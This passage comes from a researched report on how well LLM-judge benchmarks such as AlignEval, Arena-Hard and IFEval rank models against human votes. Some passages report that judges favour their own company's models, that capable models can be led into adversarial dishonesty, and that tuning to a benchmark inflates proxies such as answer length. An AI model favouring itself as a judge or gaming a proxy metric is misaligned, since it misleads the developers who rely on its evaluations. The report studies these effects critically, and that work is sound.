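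The choice of oracle mattered more. Each of the 15 models replaced GPT-4o in turn and was excluded from the ranking when it did, since it would agree perfectly with itself. With Llama 3 70B as the oracle, the correlation on Arena-Hard was still about 0.9, but most of the others gave much lower values than GPT-4o, especially small models such as Llama 3 8B. An oracle that guessed at random would give a correlation of about zero, because both rankings would be meaningless.

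A high correlation therefore shows that the oracle's preferences are stable, but they could still be bad. If an oracle always preferred the longer answer, models that write long answers would rank high as generators, and models that favour long answers would rank high as judges. If the same models did both, generation-evaluation consistency would be high even if users disliked long answers.

### Filtering out unstable verdicts

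All three correlations depend on a filter that removed more than half of the material. GPT-4o compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it preferred whichever answer came first both times, Liu and colleagues dropped the pair from the judging test. They say the likely reasons for such reversals are that the answers are too similar for an objective preference or that GPT-4o is guessing.

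| Instructions | Removed by the filter | Correlation without filter | Correlation with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 58.3% | 0.743 | 0.839 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.7% | 0.793 | 0.971 |

Filtering also makes kappa easy to interpret. Every remaining pair appears in both orders, so GPT-4o picks the first answer exactly half the time and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so a kappa of 0.8 means that a model agrees with GPT-4o on 90% of the pairs.

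There is a good case for discarding half the data, although doing so to get a better correlation looks suspicious. A label that flips with the order of the answers is weak evidence of quality, and scoring judges against such labels mostly adds noise. The filter also applies only to the judging test. The writing ranking still includes the unstable pairs, counting each as one win and one loss. The result therefore shows that agreement with GPT-4o on clear cases predicts how highly GPT-4o rates a model's writing in general, including in close cases, but it doesn't show that the models can judge close cases.

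The filter also doesn't remove biases that are independent of order. An oracle that always prefers the longer answer would pass every time. A model can also repeat a verdict without getting it right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave exactly the same score on repeated runs 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but that this stability clearly differed from agreement with human ratings.

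*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. Judges may also share their biases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did. The study concludes that the judges were following "a shared model pattern". Even so, the judges and annotators all ranked the three set-ups in the same order, so a shared bias doesn't always distort a ranking.

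### How AlignEval is built

AlignEval turns the Arena-Hard half of the experiment into a benchmark. Liu and colleagues took the pairs that passed the filter, each with one answer from one of the 15 models and one from the GPT-4 baseline, and kept one randomly chosen order per pair to save computation. This left 2,671 comparisons, which they labeled twice, once with GPT-4o and once with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new model's score is the kappa between its choices on these comparisons and one of the label sets. The same method works with human labels, and for comparison they built a version from 4,188 pairs in the public dataset HelpSteer3 in which human annotators had strongly preferred one answer.

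Models vary widely in how well they agree with GPT-4o's labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a kappa of 0.808, or about 90% agreement, while Llama 3 8B has a kappa of 0.064, or about 53% agreement, which is barely better than chance.

A model that judges answers well doesn't necessarily write good ones. For example, it may correctly reject a 600-word answer to a request for "less than 487 words" and then write 600 words itself. Liu and colleagues compare judging to planning and writing to execution. To test execution, they add IFEval, which scores a model's own answers. The combined benchmark, AlignEval+, averages a model's ranks on the judging test and IFEval.

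The two tests can rank the same model differently. Of the 23 models that Liu and colleagues ranked this way, Qwen 1.5 72B comes 15th as a judge and 20th on IFEval, for an average of 17.5. Llama 3 8B comes last as a judge but 17th on IFEval, for an average of 20. AlignEval+ is harder to inflate by training a model only to judge, and it matched Chatbot Arena's ranking about as well as benchmarks with LLM judges did. But IFEval covers only the part of execution that a program can check. A model that recognises a clear explanation but can't write one could still do well on both tests.

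### Models that share the oracle's taste

Changing the label set changes the ranking, even when the pairs stay the same. With GPT-4o's labels, an earlier version of GPT-4o ranks second of the 23 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first and the earlier GPT-4o ties for seventh.

Liu and colleagues call this self-preference, a term that usually refers to a judge favouring its own writing. Here a model scores higher for making the same choices as a closely related model. They suggest using several oracles to reduce the bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is related to neither oracle, came in the top two with both label sets. The engineer's ranking could still be biased if only some of the twenty versions were trained on GPT-4o's answers, because those versions could learn GPT-4o's preferences and score higher for that reason alone.

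### Eight stronger models

The correlation of 0.971 comes from the same 15 models whose answers fill the stored pairs. For the benchmark itself, Liu and colleagues added eight more, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o gave all eight a win rate above 57% as writers, a level that only two of the original 15 reached. The published results list each model's win rate with GPT-4o as the judge beside its AlignEval score, so anyone can recalculate the consistency for different groups:

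| Group | Models | Correlation between writing and judging ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 15 | 0.97 |
| All models | 23 | 0.89 |
| Added models only | 8 | 0.38 |
| Twelve best writers | 12 | 0.36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the second-highest win rate as a writer but ranks tenth as a judge, while Llama 3.3 70B ranks twelfth as a writer and fifth as a judge. Groups of eight or twelve models are too small for a precise estimate, and the true correlation among strong models could be close to zero or above 0.7. But we would expect the drop if much of the overall correlation came from the gap between weak and strong models, as in Schultzberg's example of two pooled groups. Developers usually care most about the comparison among the best writers.

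In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to tests of LLM judges. They observe that researchers establish judges' reliability in a setting substantially different from model development, and propose testing judges on pairs of systems closer in capability.

### Why a good judge might be a good writer

The simplest explanation for the link is that judging answers and producing them draw on the same general ability. A model that can predict that a loop will crash on an empty file can avoid the mistake in its own program and spot it in another model's.

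Before AlignEval, *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had 15 models judge each other's answers without human labels, assuming that stronger models would judge more accurately. To test this, it weighted the models' votes in different ways and counted how many of the 105 pairs of models came out in the wrong order compared with human votes. On Chatbot Arena data, equal weights put 24 pairs in the wrong order. Giving the most weight to the models that people ranked highest reduced this only to 23. Letting an algorithm choose weights so that each model's influence matched its score reduced it to 18.

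Tasks with answer keys give stronger support because the correct verdict doesn't depend on an oracle's preferences. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Across models, the Pearson correlation between accuracy at solving problems and accuracy at judging solutions was 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 on a general knowledge test and 0.899 in programming. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves instead of ranks.

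The link between answering well and judging well is much weaker across questions for a single model than it is across models. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then judge whether three mostly weaker models had answered them correctly. Models that answered better were again better judges. Each model also seemed at first to judge much better on the questions it could answer. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 405B had a judging score (F1, out of 100) of 89 on questions it could answer and 33 on questions it couldn't.

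Most of that difference had another cause. The judges were too ready to call an answer correct, which does no harm on easy questions, where the answer usually is correct. To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. Let O be whether the judge model answers a question correctly itself, V whether its verdict on the other model's answer is right, and A whether that other answer is correct. Then

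r(O,V given A) = [r(O,V) − r(O,A) × r(V,A)] / √[(1 − r(O,A)²)(1 − r(V,A)²)].

They report 33 such correlations, for 11 models on three datasets; 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On the grade-school mathematics dataset, the strongest models got nearly every question right, which left little variation to correlate. But on MMLU-Pro, where those models made plenty of mistakes, all 11 correlations were below 0.3.

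Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability. This is consistent with the ranking result, since AlignEval depends only on better writers being better judges overall, not on the same questions. But if knowing the answer to a question helps a model only a little in judging answers to it, the correlation across models probably comes from broad differences in capability, due to factors such as size and quality of training. The engineer's twenty versions share a base model, so most of those differences are absent. One version may write better because it learned a friendlier tone or a more useful level of detail from its training data, and these results don't show that it would also become a better judge.

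The link grew stronger when Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, only models that answered more than half of the questions correctly judged better with the reference, because a wrong reference misleads the judge. AlignEval gives the model no such reference and tells it not to explain its choice.

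### When checking is easier than writing

Models can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several forms of this gap, including a factual one, where picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it, and a computational one, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an extreme case involving Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. After training, a model based on Pythia-1B, a small open model, accurately told valid cycles from invalid ones but could not generate a single correct cycle.

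A gap between how well models judge answers and how well they write them doesn't by itself make a ranking wrong. If every model judges 20 points better than it writes, the order is the same in both roles. The order can also stay the same if the gap grows with capability. *UQ* (2025) found a growing gap on hard questions, where accuracy at checking other models' answers rose faster than accuracy at answering. But the ranking can be wrong if training changes the gap for some models and not others. Training can do this. For example, it taught the Pythia model to check cycles without teaching it to write them.

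### Stored pairs and newer models

AlignEval can also penalize a model for judging better than GPT-4o, because it treats GPT-4o's choice as correct. A model that notices a bug GPT-4o missed loses a point for preferring the working program. This hardly matters among weak models, because most of their disagreements with GPT-4o are their own mistakes. For a model that judges better than GPT-4o, a larger share of the disagreements will be GPT-4o's mistakes, so past a certain point better judgment can lower the score.

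New pairs with answers from stronger models would make the test harder, but the labels might be less accurate. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as checkers with 15 as writers and found that wrong answers were much harder to detect when they came from stronger writers, which make fewer basic slips. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested 22 judges on whether answers followed instructions. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.609 with the correct order, compared with 0.755 for people, and judges did worse as the answers improved.

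LLM judges can also fail on harder prompts. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) had an LLM judge rank sets of answers to more than 15,000 reasoning questions. On the questions where correct answers were rarest, the judge ranked a wrong answer above a right one more than half the time.

### One score for several skills

Summarizing a judge with a single kappa also assumes that judging is one ability. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on answers with different kinds of planted error. Judges that were better at spotting invented facts tended to be worse at noticing that an answer had left out an important qualification (ρ = −0.86). On one set of hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%, but it caught only 59.2% of the omissions, 11.3 points behind the smaller Claude Haiku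 4.5. The exact correlation is uncertain with only seven judges, but changing the mix of errors in the stored pairs could change how the models rank.

Newer and larger models aren't always better judges either. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) had 25 models score records of customer-service agents at work and tested whether they gave the better of two records the higher score. The small GPT-5.4 Nano was right on 79.4% of pairs, about the same as the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.7%. Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, got 70.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from August 2026, at 67.0%. The test counts equal scores as errors, but Llama still leads when they are excluded, with about 91% to DeepSeek's 84%. Small differences mean little, because the labels came from model-written instructions that made one agent in each pair behave worse, and people agreed with those labels on only about 85% of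 a sample.

The format of the test may explain some surprises. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a sensitivity γ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(a − b))).

When two models are one unit apart in strength, Qwen 2.5 7B (γ = 1.419) prefers the stronger one about 81% of the time. A DeepSeek model ten times its size, trained to reason step by step before answering, does so 51% of the time (γ = 0.046). The instructions in this experiment forbade reasoning and capped the output at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so the DeepSeek model's low score may reflect trouble with the format more than poor judgment. AlignEval's prompt also requires a choice without reasoning, so a developer who uses it to compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one could underrate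 the reasoning model, even if users would prefer its answers.

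## How closely benchmark rankings match human votes

Liu and colleagues also correlated the rankings from AlignEval and several older benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 23 models as of 18 April 2025. They used Arena's style-controlled ranking, which statistically corrects the human votes for the effects of answer length and formatting.

| Benchmark | Correlation with Arena | Correlation when averaged with IFEval |
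|---|---|---|
| IFEval (loose score) | 0.919 | – |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's labels | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| MixEval (hard version) | 0.816 | 0.900 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |

The last column averages each model's rank on the benchmark with its rank on IFEval, so its two AlignEval figures are for AlignEval+. AlignEval+ reaches a correlation of 0.946, which is impressive for a method that needs no judge to score a new model. But Arena-Hard reaches the same figure once IFEval is added, and GPT-4o as a plain judge of the Arena-Hard answers reaches 0.958. IFEval alone reaches 0.919, so its 541 prompts and short program are enough to get most of AlignEval+'s agreement with the voters.

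Human labels didn't improve the correlation, which was only 0.813 for the version of the judging test that uses HelpSteer3's human preferences. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because HelpSteer3's makers chose its instructions less carefully.

Every benchmark in the comparison agreed less with Arena than its developers had reported at release. Gao and colleagues put the earlier figure for both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard at around 0.95, which is about 0.2 higher than AlpacaEval's figure in this comparison. Liu and colleagues suspect that agreement fell because their stronger set of models is harder to rank. Agreement also depends on whether Arena's ranking controls for style. Without style control, AlpacaEval rises to 0.815 and Arena-Hard to 0.936, but MixEval falls to 0.727. The figures reported at release may also be too high, because developers can try several designs and keep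 the one that best matches the votes they already have.

### Why a formatting test does so well

Surprisingly, the best single predictor of human votes is IFEval, which is scored by a program that counts words and looks for commas. One explanation is that IFEval measures more than formatting, since a model that misses one of three explicit constraints probably also misses parts of ordinary requests. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 11 models on 15 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. IFEval's correlation with the other benchmarks in its group, which test knowledge and emotional intelligence as well as instruction following, averaged 0.75, so on average they put about 48 of the 55 pairs in the same order as IFEval.

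IFEval also separates models well, with scores from 37% to 87% in Qian and colleagues' data. A benchmark can't rank models that all get the same score. But a wide spread doesn't fully explain IFEval's correlation with Arena, because Arena-Hard's scores for the 23 models vary even more widely, from 16.1 to 83.0, and its correlation with Arena is slightly lower.

A third possible explanation is that Arena's voters and LLM judges share a preference for long, neatly formatted answers. Style control, which removes the effect of that preference from the votes, would then lower the correlation for benchmarks that use a judge but not for IFEval. The order does flip without style control, with Arena-Hard leading at 0.936 and IFEval dropping to 0.893. However, if the shared preference were the full explanation, removing style effects from Arena-Hard as well should restore its agreement with the style-controlled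 votes. Instead, this lowers the correlation from 0.905 to 0.882.

With 23 models, a lead of 0.014 over Arena-Hard could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for AlignEval's correlation of 0.885 is 0.74 to 0.95, which includes most of the other correlations in the table. It is safe to conclude that IFEval predicts Arena's ranking of a varied set of models about as well as an LLM judge does, without paying for a judge.

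### The ten best models

Few developers need help telling Gemini 2.0 Flash from Gemma 2 2B, so the correlation below covers only the ten models that Arena ranked highest. It was calculated for this report from Liu and colleagues' published scores, using AlignEval with Claude's labels. Tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Model | Arena rank among the ten | AlignEval score | AlignEval rank | Squared difference |
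|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 73.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2 | 70.1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 | 67.0 | 7.5 | 20.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 73.9 | 1 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 68.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 67.2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.5 | 67.0 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 62.0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 61.4 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 72.7 | 3 | 49 |

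The squared differences add up to 86.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.47 after a small adjustment for ties. The correlation for all 23 models was 0.885. The same calculation gives 0.34 for Arena-Hard, 0.16 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.49 for MixEval, which had a lower correlation than both AlignEval and Arena-Hard in the full comparison.

Statisticians call the main cause restriction of range. Suppose a benchmark score equals true quality plus some scatter, and the scatter is equally large for good and bad models. Among 23 very different models, the differences in quality dwarf the scatter. Among the ten best, the quality differences shrink and the scatter doesn't, so it has more influence on the order. If r is the correlation in the full group, and the spread of quality in the smaller group is k times the spread in the full group, the new correlation is

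r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

The ten models held positions 10 to 51 on Arena's full leaderboard, while all 23 held positions 10 to 119. The standard deviation for the ten is 0.39 times that for the 23. With r = 0.885, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.60. AlignEval's correlation could therefore fall that far even if it were equally accurate for strong and weak models.

The remaining gap between 0.60 and 0.47 could easily be due to chance. With ten models, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.85. Qwen 2.5 72B alone accounts for more than half of the squared differences, and the correlation without it would be 0.78. There's no good reason to leave it out, but a result that depends this much on one model can't settle how well AlignEval ranks strong models.

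The engineer with twenty versions of one model is comparing a much narrower range of quality. If the versions' quality varied a tenth as much as that of the 23 models, the formula would give a correlation of 0.19. The actual correlation may be higher, because part of the scatter comes from differences between model families, such as Claude's and Llama's writing styles, and versions of the same model differ much less in these ways.

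Direct tests on closely rated models also show a sharp drop in agreement with human votes. Gao and colleagues calculated Kendall's correlation using only pairs of models with close Arena ratings whose margins of error didn't overlap. This meant voters had a clear favourite in every pair. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, the correlation fell by about 0.25 for pairs around 40 points apart. On the Elo scale, the better model in such a pair wins about 56% of decisive votes. Almost every combination of judge and prompts showed the same decline.

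Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, found something similar with thousands of open models and five standard benchmarks. They ranked the models by helpfulness using a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences), not human votes. The plain average of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.33 with this ranking among models with at least 30 billion parameters, and 0.15 among those with at least 70 billion. Giving more weight to the most informative questions, which they identified using other models, raised the second correlation to 0.71. With a different reward model, it raised the correlation only from 0.04 to 0.33. A benchmark's individual questions may therefore predict preferences better than its average does, but choosing the weights requires preference data on other models.

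Rankings can be unreliable even on tasks with checkable answers. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real software bugs, and tests check their fixes. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbouring agents in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the error in the tests.

### Choosing the parts of a benchmark

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in their prompts, their judges' instructions and the way they combine verdicts, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show which of these differences matters. Gao and colleagues varied one component at a time. They ranked 18 models with 12 judges and compared each ranking with Arena's.

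The choice of judge affected the correlation most. When the judge simply chose between two answers on Arena-Hard's prompts, the correlation was 0.94 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.28 with Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval's prompts, it ranged from 0.91 with GPT-4 Turbo to −0.13 with Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.1 70B, an inexpensive open model, was among the best judges, reaching 0.93 on Arena-Hard's prompts.

Switching from AlpacaEval's prompts to Arena-Hard's raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.88 to 0.94. Gao and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that Arena-Hard's prompts always did better. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B scored each answer separately, its correlation was 0.88 on AlpacaEval's prompts and only 0.72 on Arena-Hard's.

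Rankings usually matched human votes less closely when the judge model used Arena-Hard's five-point scale than when it simply picked the better of two answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, agreement fell from 0.93 to 0.84 on Arena-Hard's prompts and from 0.90 to 0.50 on AlpacaEval's. Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with the scale's more complicated instructions. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better with the scale on Arena-Hard's prompts.

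When a judge simply picked the better of two answers, the method for combining its verdicts hardly mattered. The Bradley-Terry model and a simple count of wins gave identical rankings when every model was compared with every other. The method mattered a lot when a weaker judge scored answers one at a time, because such a judge may give almost every answer the same score, so the averages barely differ. On AlpacaEval's prompts, averaging Llama 3.1 70B's scores gave a correlation of 0.56 with human votes. Using the same scores only to decide which of two answers won each prompt raised the correlation to 0.88.

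Gao and colleagues recommend spending a fixed budget on more prompts rather than more comparisons per prompt. Comparing every model with one baseline worked about as well as comparing all of them with each other, at least for strong judges. This supports the single-baseline design that Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval already use, which needs fewer comparisons.

### Accurate verdicts and accurate rankings

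An LLM judge's ranking depends on which model its errors favour as well as how many it makes, so choosing a judge by its accuracy on single verdicts, as people often do, can be misleading. Suppose two models answer 10,000 prompts, and users prefer model X's answer on 5,500 and model Y's on 4,500. A judge that is right 70% of the time and makes random errors picks X on 70% of the 5,500 prompts and 30% of the 4,500, or 5,200 in all, so X still wins. A second judge is right 90% of the time, but all 1,000 of its errors favour Y because Y writes longer answers. It picks X on only 4,500 prompts and wrongly ranks Y first.

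Gao and colleagues ranked their judges once by accuracy on single items and once by how well they ordered the models. The two rankings of judges differed substantially, even when both came from the same prompts and answers. Han and Kim (2026) report in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* that Gera and colleagues, who tested 48 judge set-ups in JuStRank, also found that how well a judge scores single items can differ from how well it ranks models.

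Han and Kim ran a newer test in which people and LLMs judged the same answers. Five judges compared answers from nine models in 4,000 Arena battles. Han and Kim set their criteria before seeing the results, and they expected poor agreement on single battles but good rankings.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Kendall's correlation with the voters' ranking | Pairs of models in the voters' order, out of 36 |
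|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

The median correlation was 0.67, short of the predicted 0.8. The top two judges produced good rankings even though their verdicts often contradicted individual voters. Their kappas understate their agreement with voters, because the judges could declare ties but the sample contained only votes with a winner, so every tie counted as a disagreement. But no judge in the study matched individual votes well and ranked poorly. Apart from ties, the five judges are in the same order on both measures.

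Han and Kim point out that Haiku's preferences are closer than Opus's to those of Arena's voters, which doesn't make Haiku's verdicts more correct. A buyer might have expected Opus, the larger and more expensive model, to do better.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a judge that consistently errs in one direction. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of models where voters clearly preferred one. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reached the voters' conclusion on 22 of them with 25 verdicts each. On eight of the pairs, it took more than 25 human votes to do the same. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs even with 100 verdicts. GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models, while Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite each favoured their own company's.

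Checking a result with a second judge helps less than it seems to. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 pairs, and requiring them to agree didn't improve this because they made the same mistake. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but the two together reached a conclusion on only eight pairs. A developer without human votes can't tell which case applies. In an analysis by Arena's team, which Han and Kim cite, when all twelve judges picked the same answer, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Either the judges share a bias or individual voters are erratic, and one vote per battle isn't enough to tell which.

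A judge's accuracy on single items also depends on the test set. In *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges on three sets of labelled answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels record experts' preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. A developer could therefore pick a very different judge by checking accuracy on a different set. The researchers did not rank the models that wrote the answers, so their results can't show that an accurate judge produces a bad ranking.

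Agreement with humans also depends on the kind of task. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports that LLM judges' rankings of marketing ideas typically correlated at 0.35 or less with those of human panels. Answers to technical prompts like Arena-Hard's probably give judges more to base a ranking on than slogans do.

### When better benchmark scores go with worse ratings

Arena's overall ranking combines every kind of request into one number. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, looked at 55 areas and categories separately, including code, writing, factual questions and safety. They paid 2,104 annotators to compare four Llama 2 Chat models with GPT-3.5 on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale. They also ran the four models on 160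 standard benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge, reasoning or code with fixed answers.

Most benchmarks tracked the human ratings closely. Some of the best predictors had little to do with conversation, such as a set of multiple-choice questions about nutrition. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had little relation to most benchmarks. Models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings for safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty ("adversarial" prompts try to provoke bad behaviour). Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into such behaviour.

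If this holds, it is alarming for safety teams, because the version with the highest scores could be the least safe one. But each correlation in the study is based on only four models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in 24. The study's 160 benchmarks and 55 kinds of rating give 8,800 correlations, and many would look strong by chance.

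The four models also come from one family and differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so size alone could explain many of the positive correlations. A slight problem with the largest model's safety training could by itself produce a negative correlation between safety and most of the benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from the other three with some success, but caution against reading much into this because the sample is so small. Their study gives a good reason to measure safety separately, but only weak evidence that safety generally gets worse as benchmark scores rise.

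### Whether rankings carry over to other tests

Some researchers think critics expect the wrong thing from benchmarks. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He has argued that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, although scores rarely do.

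His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large image recognition benchmark. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, retrained the best-known network designs on it, and got the same ranking.

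Language models are harder to compare because their makers train them on different data before anyone tests them. One model may have been trained on thousands of problems in a benchmark's format and another on none. Hardt, Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo found that rankings of language models often vary a great deal between related tasks, as *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) recounts. They give every model the same training on a task before testing it, which makes the rankings agree much more. The 2026 paper gets a similar effect without a separate set of training examples. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, disagreed at first and became much more alike after this adjustment.

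That supports Hardt's view that stable differences between models exist underneath the noise. It is less useful to a company choosing which chatbot to release without further training. Testing models after extra training measures how good they could become at a task, but users get the model without that training. Users also benefit when a model handles their requests better, even if the only reason is that it was trained on similar ones.

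In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) test more broadly whether rankings agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that separated the models and scored them reliably. If rankings were generally stable, two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rank the models similarly.

Benchmarks of the same capability, such as knowledge or reasoning, mostly agreed with each other. A reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as well as it did with another reasoning benchmark. General ability probably drives both scores, and it could vary widely because the open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues also found moderate to high agreement. Each benchmark's average Kendall's correlation with others in its group was between 0.52 and 0.79.

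By contrast, safety benchmarks that share a label such as "bias" or "refusal" often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Some appear to measure something other than their label. BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, includes questions like who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

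Weak correlations don't prove that safety benchmarks are badly made, since safety may consist of several separate things. For instance, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and both rates matter to a developer.

Scoring methods also affected the rankings. Agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used an LLM judge than by whether they claimed to measure the same concept. So when a new benchmark agrees with an older one and both use an LLM judge, the judging method may be the reason.

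Hardt's finding that rankings are stable is compatible with Desai and colleagues' finding that they are unstable. A ranking carries over from one test to another when the models differ a lot in general ability and both tests depend on it. It can't be expected to carry over to safety, where the tests may not even measure the same thing. Neither line of work compares benchmarks with human votes, so stable rankings could still fail to match what users want.

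### One ranking for many users

Arena's ranking averages over its voters, so a model that wins on average may suit few of them individually. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. With Elo ratings, the average correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall one was 0.43. With the Bradley-Terry model, it was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1.

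The data look too sparse to support Gârbacea and colleagues' conclusion that many users have fundamentally different preferences from the consensus. These users averaged 59 queries spread over 20 models, which makes about six votes per model, since each vote compares two models. A model that a user truly prefers in 60% of comparisons still has a 46% chance of winning no more than three of six. Even someone who agreed completely with the consensus would therefore often end up with a rather different personal ranking.

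Bradley-Terry and Elo used the same votes, so the gap between their results makes noise an even more likely explanation. With so few votes, Bradley-Terry can give extreme strengths to models that happened to win or lose every time, while Elo ratings move only a little with each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Bradley-Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo averages away. Splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models from each half would help to decide between these explanations. If a user's two rankings matched each other better than they matched the consensus, that user's preferences would really differ from the consensus.

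Some differences in taste are surely real, since a programmer who wants short answers and a novelist who wants rich ones have good reason to vote differently. For a company, it matters more whether its customers as a group resemble Arena's voters. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data come from people who chose to use the site and vote. Developers can also choose which of their private versions to publish there. A company that makes a chatbot for nurses could find a benchmark that correlates at 0.95 with Arena and still not know which version of its chatbot nurses would prefer.

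## What happens when models are tuned to the benchmark

A correlation between a benchmark and human votes describes the models on which it was measured. It may not hold for later models if developers tune them to the benchmark. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, whose popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

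Suppose, for example, that better models write longer answers because they include more useful information. A judge that only counted words would then rank the models fairly well. But if a developer trains a model to score well with that judge, the answers will get longer without getting more useful. Length predicts quality across the existing models, but it fails the surrogacy condition when developers train for it.

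Random error in the scores does less damage. If a score is the sum of quality and independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then on average

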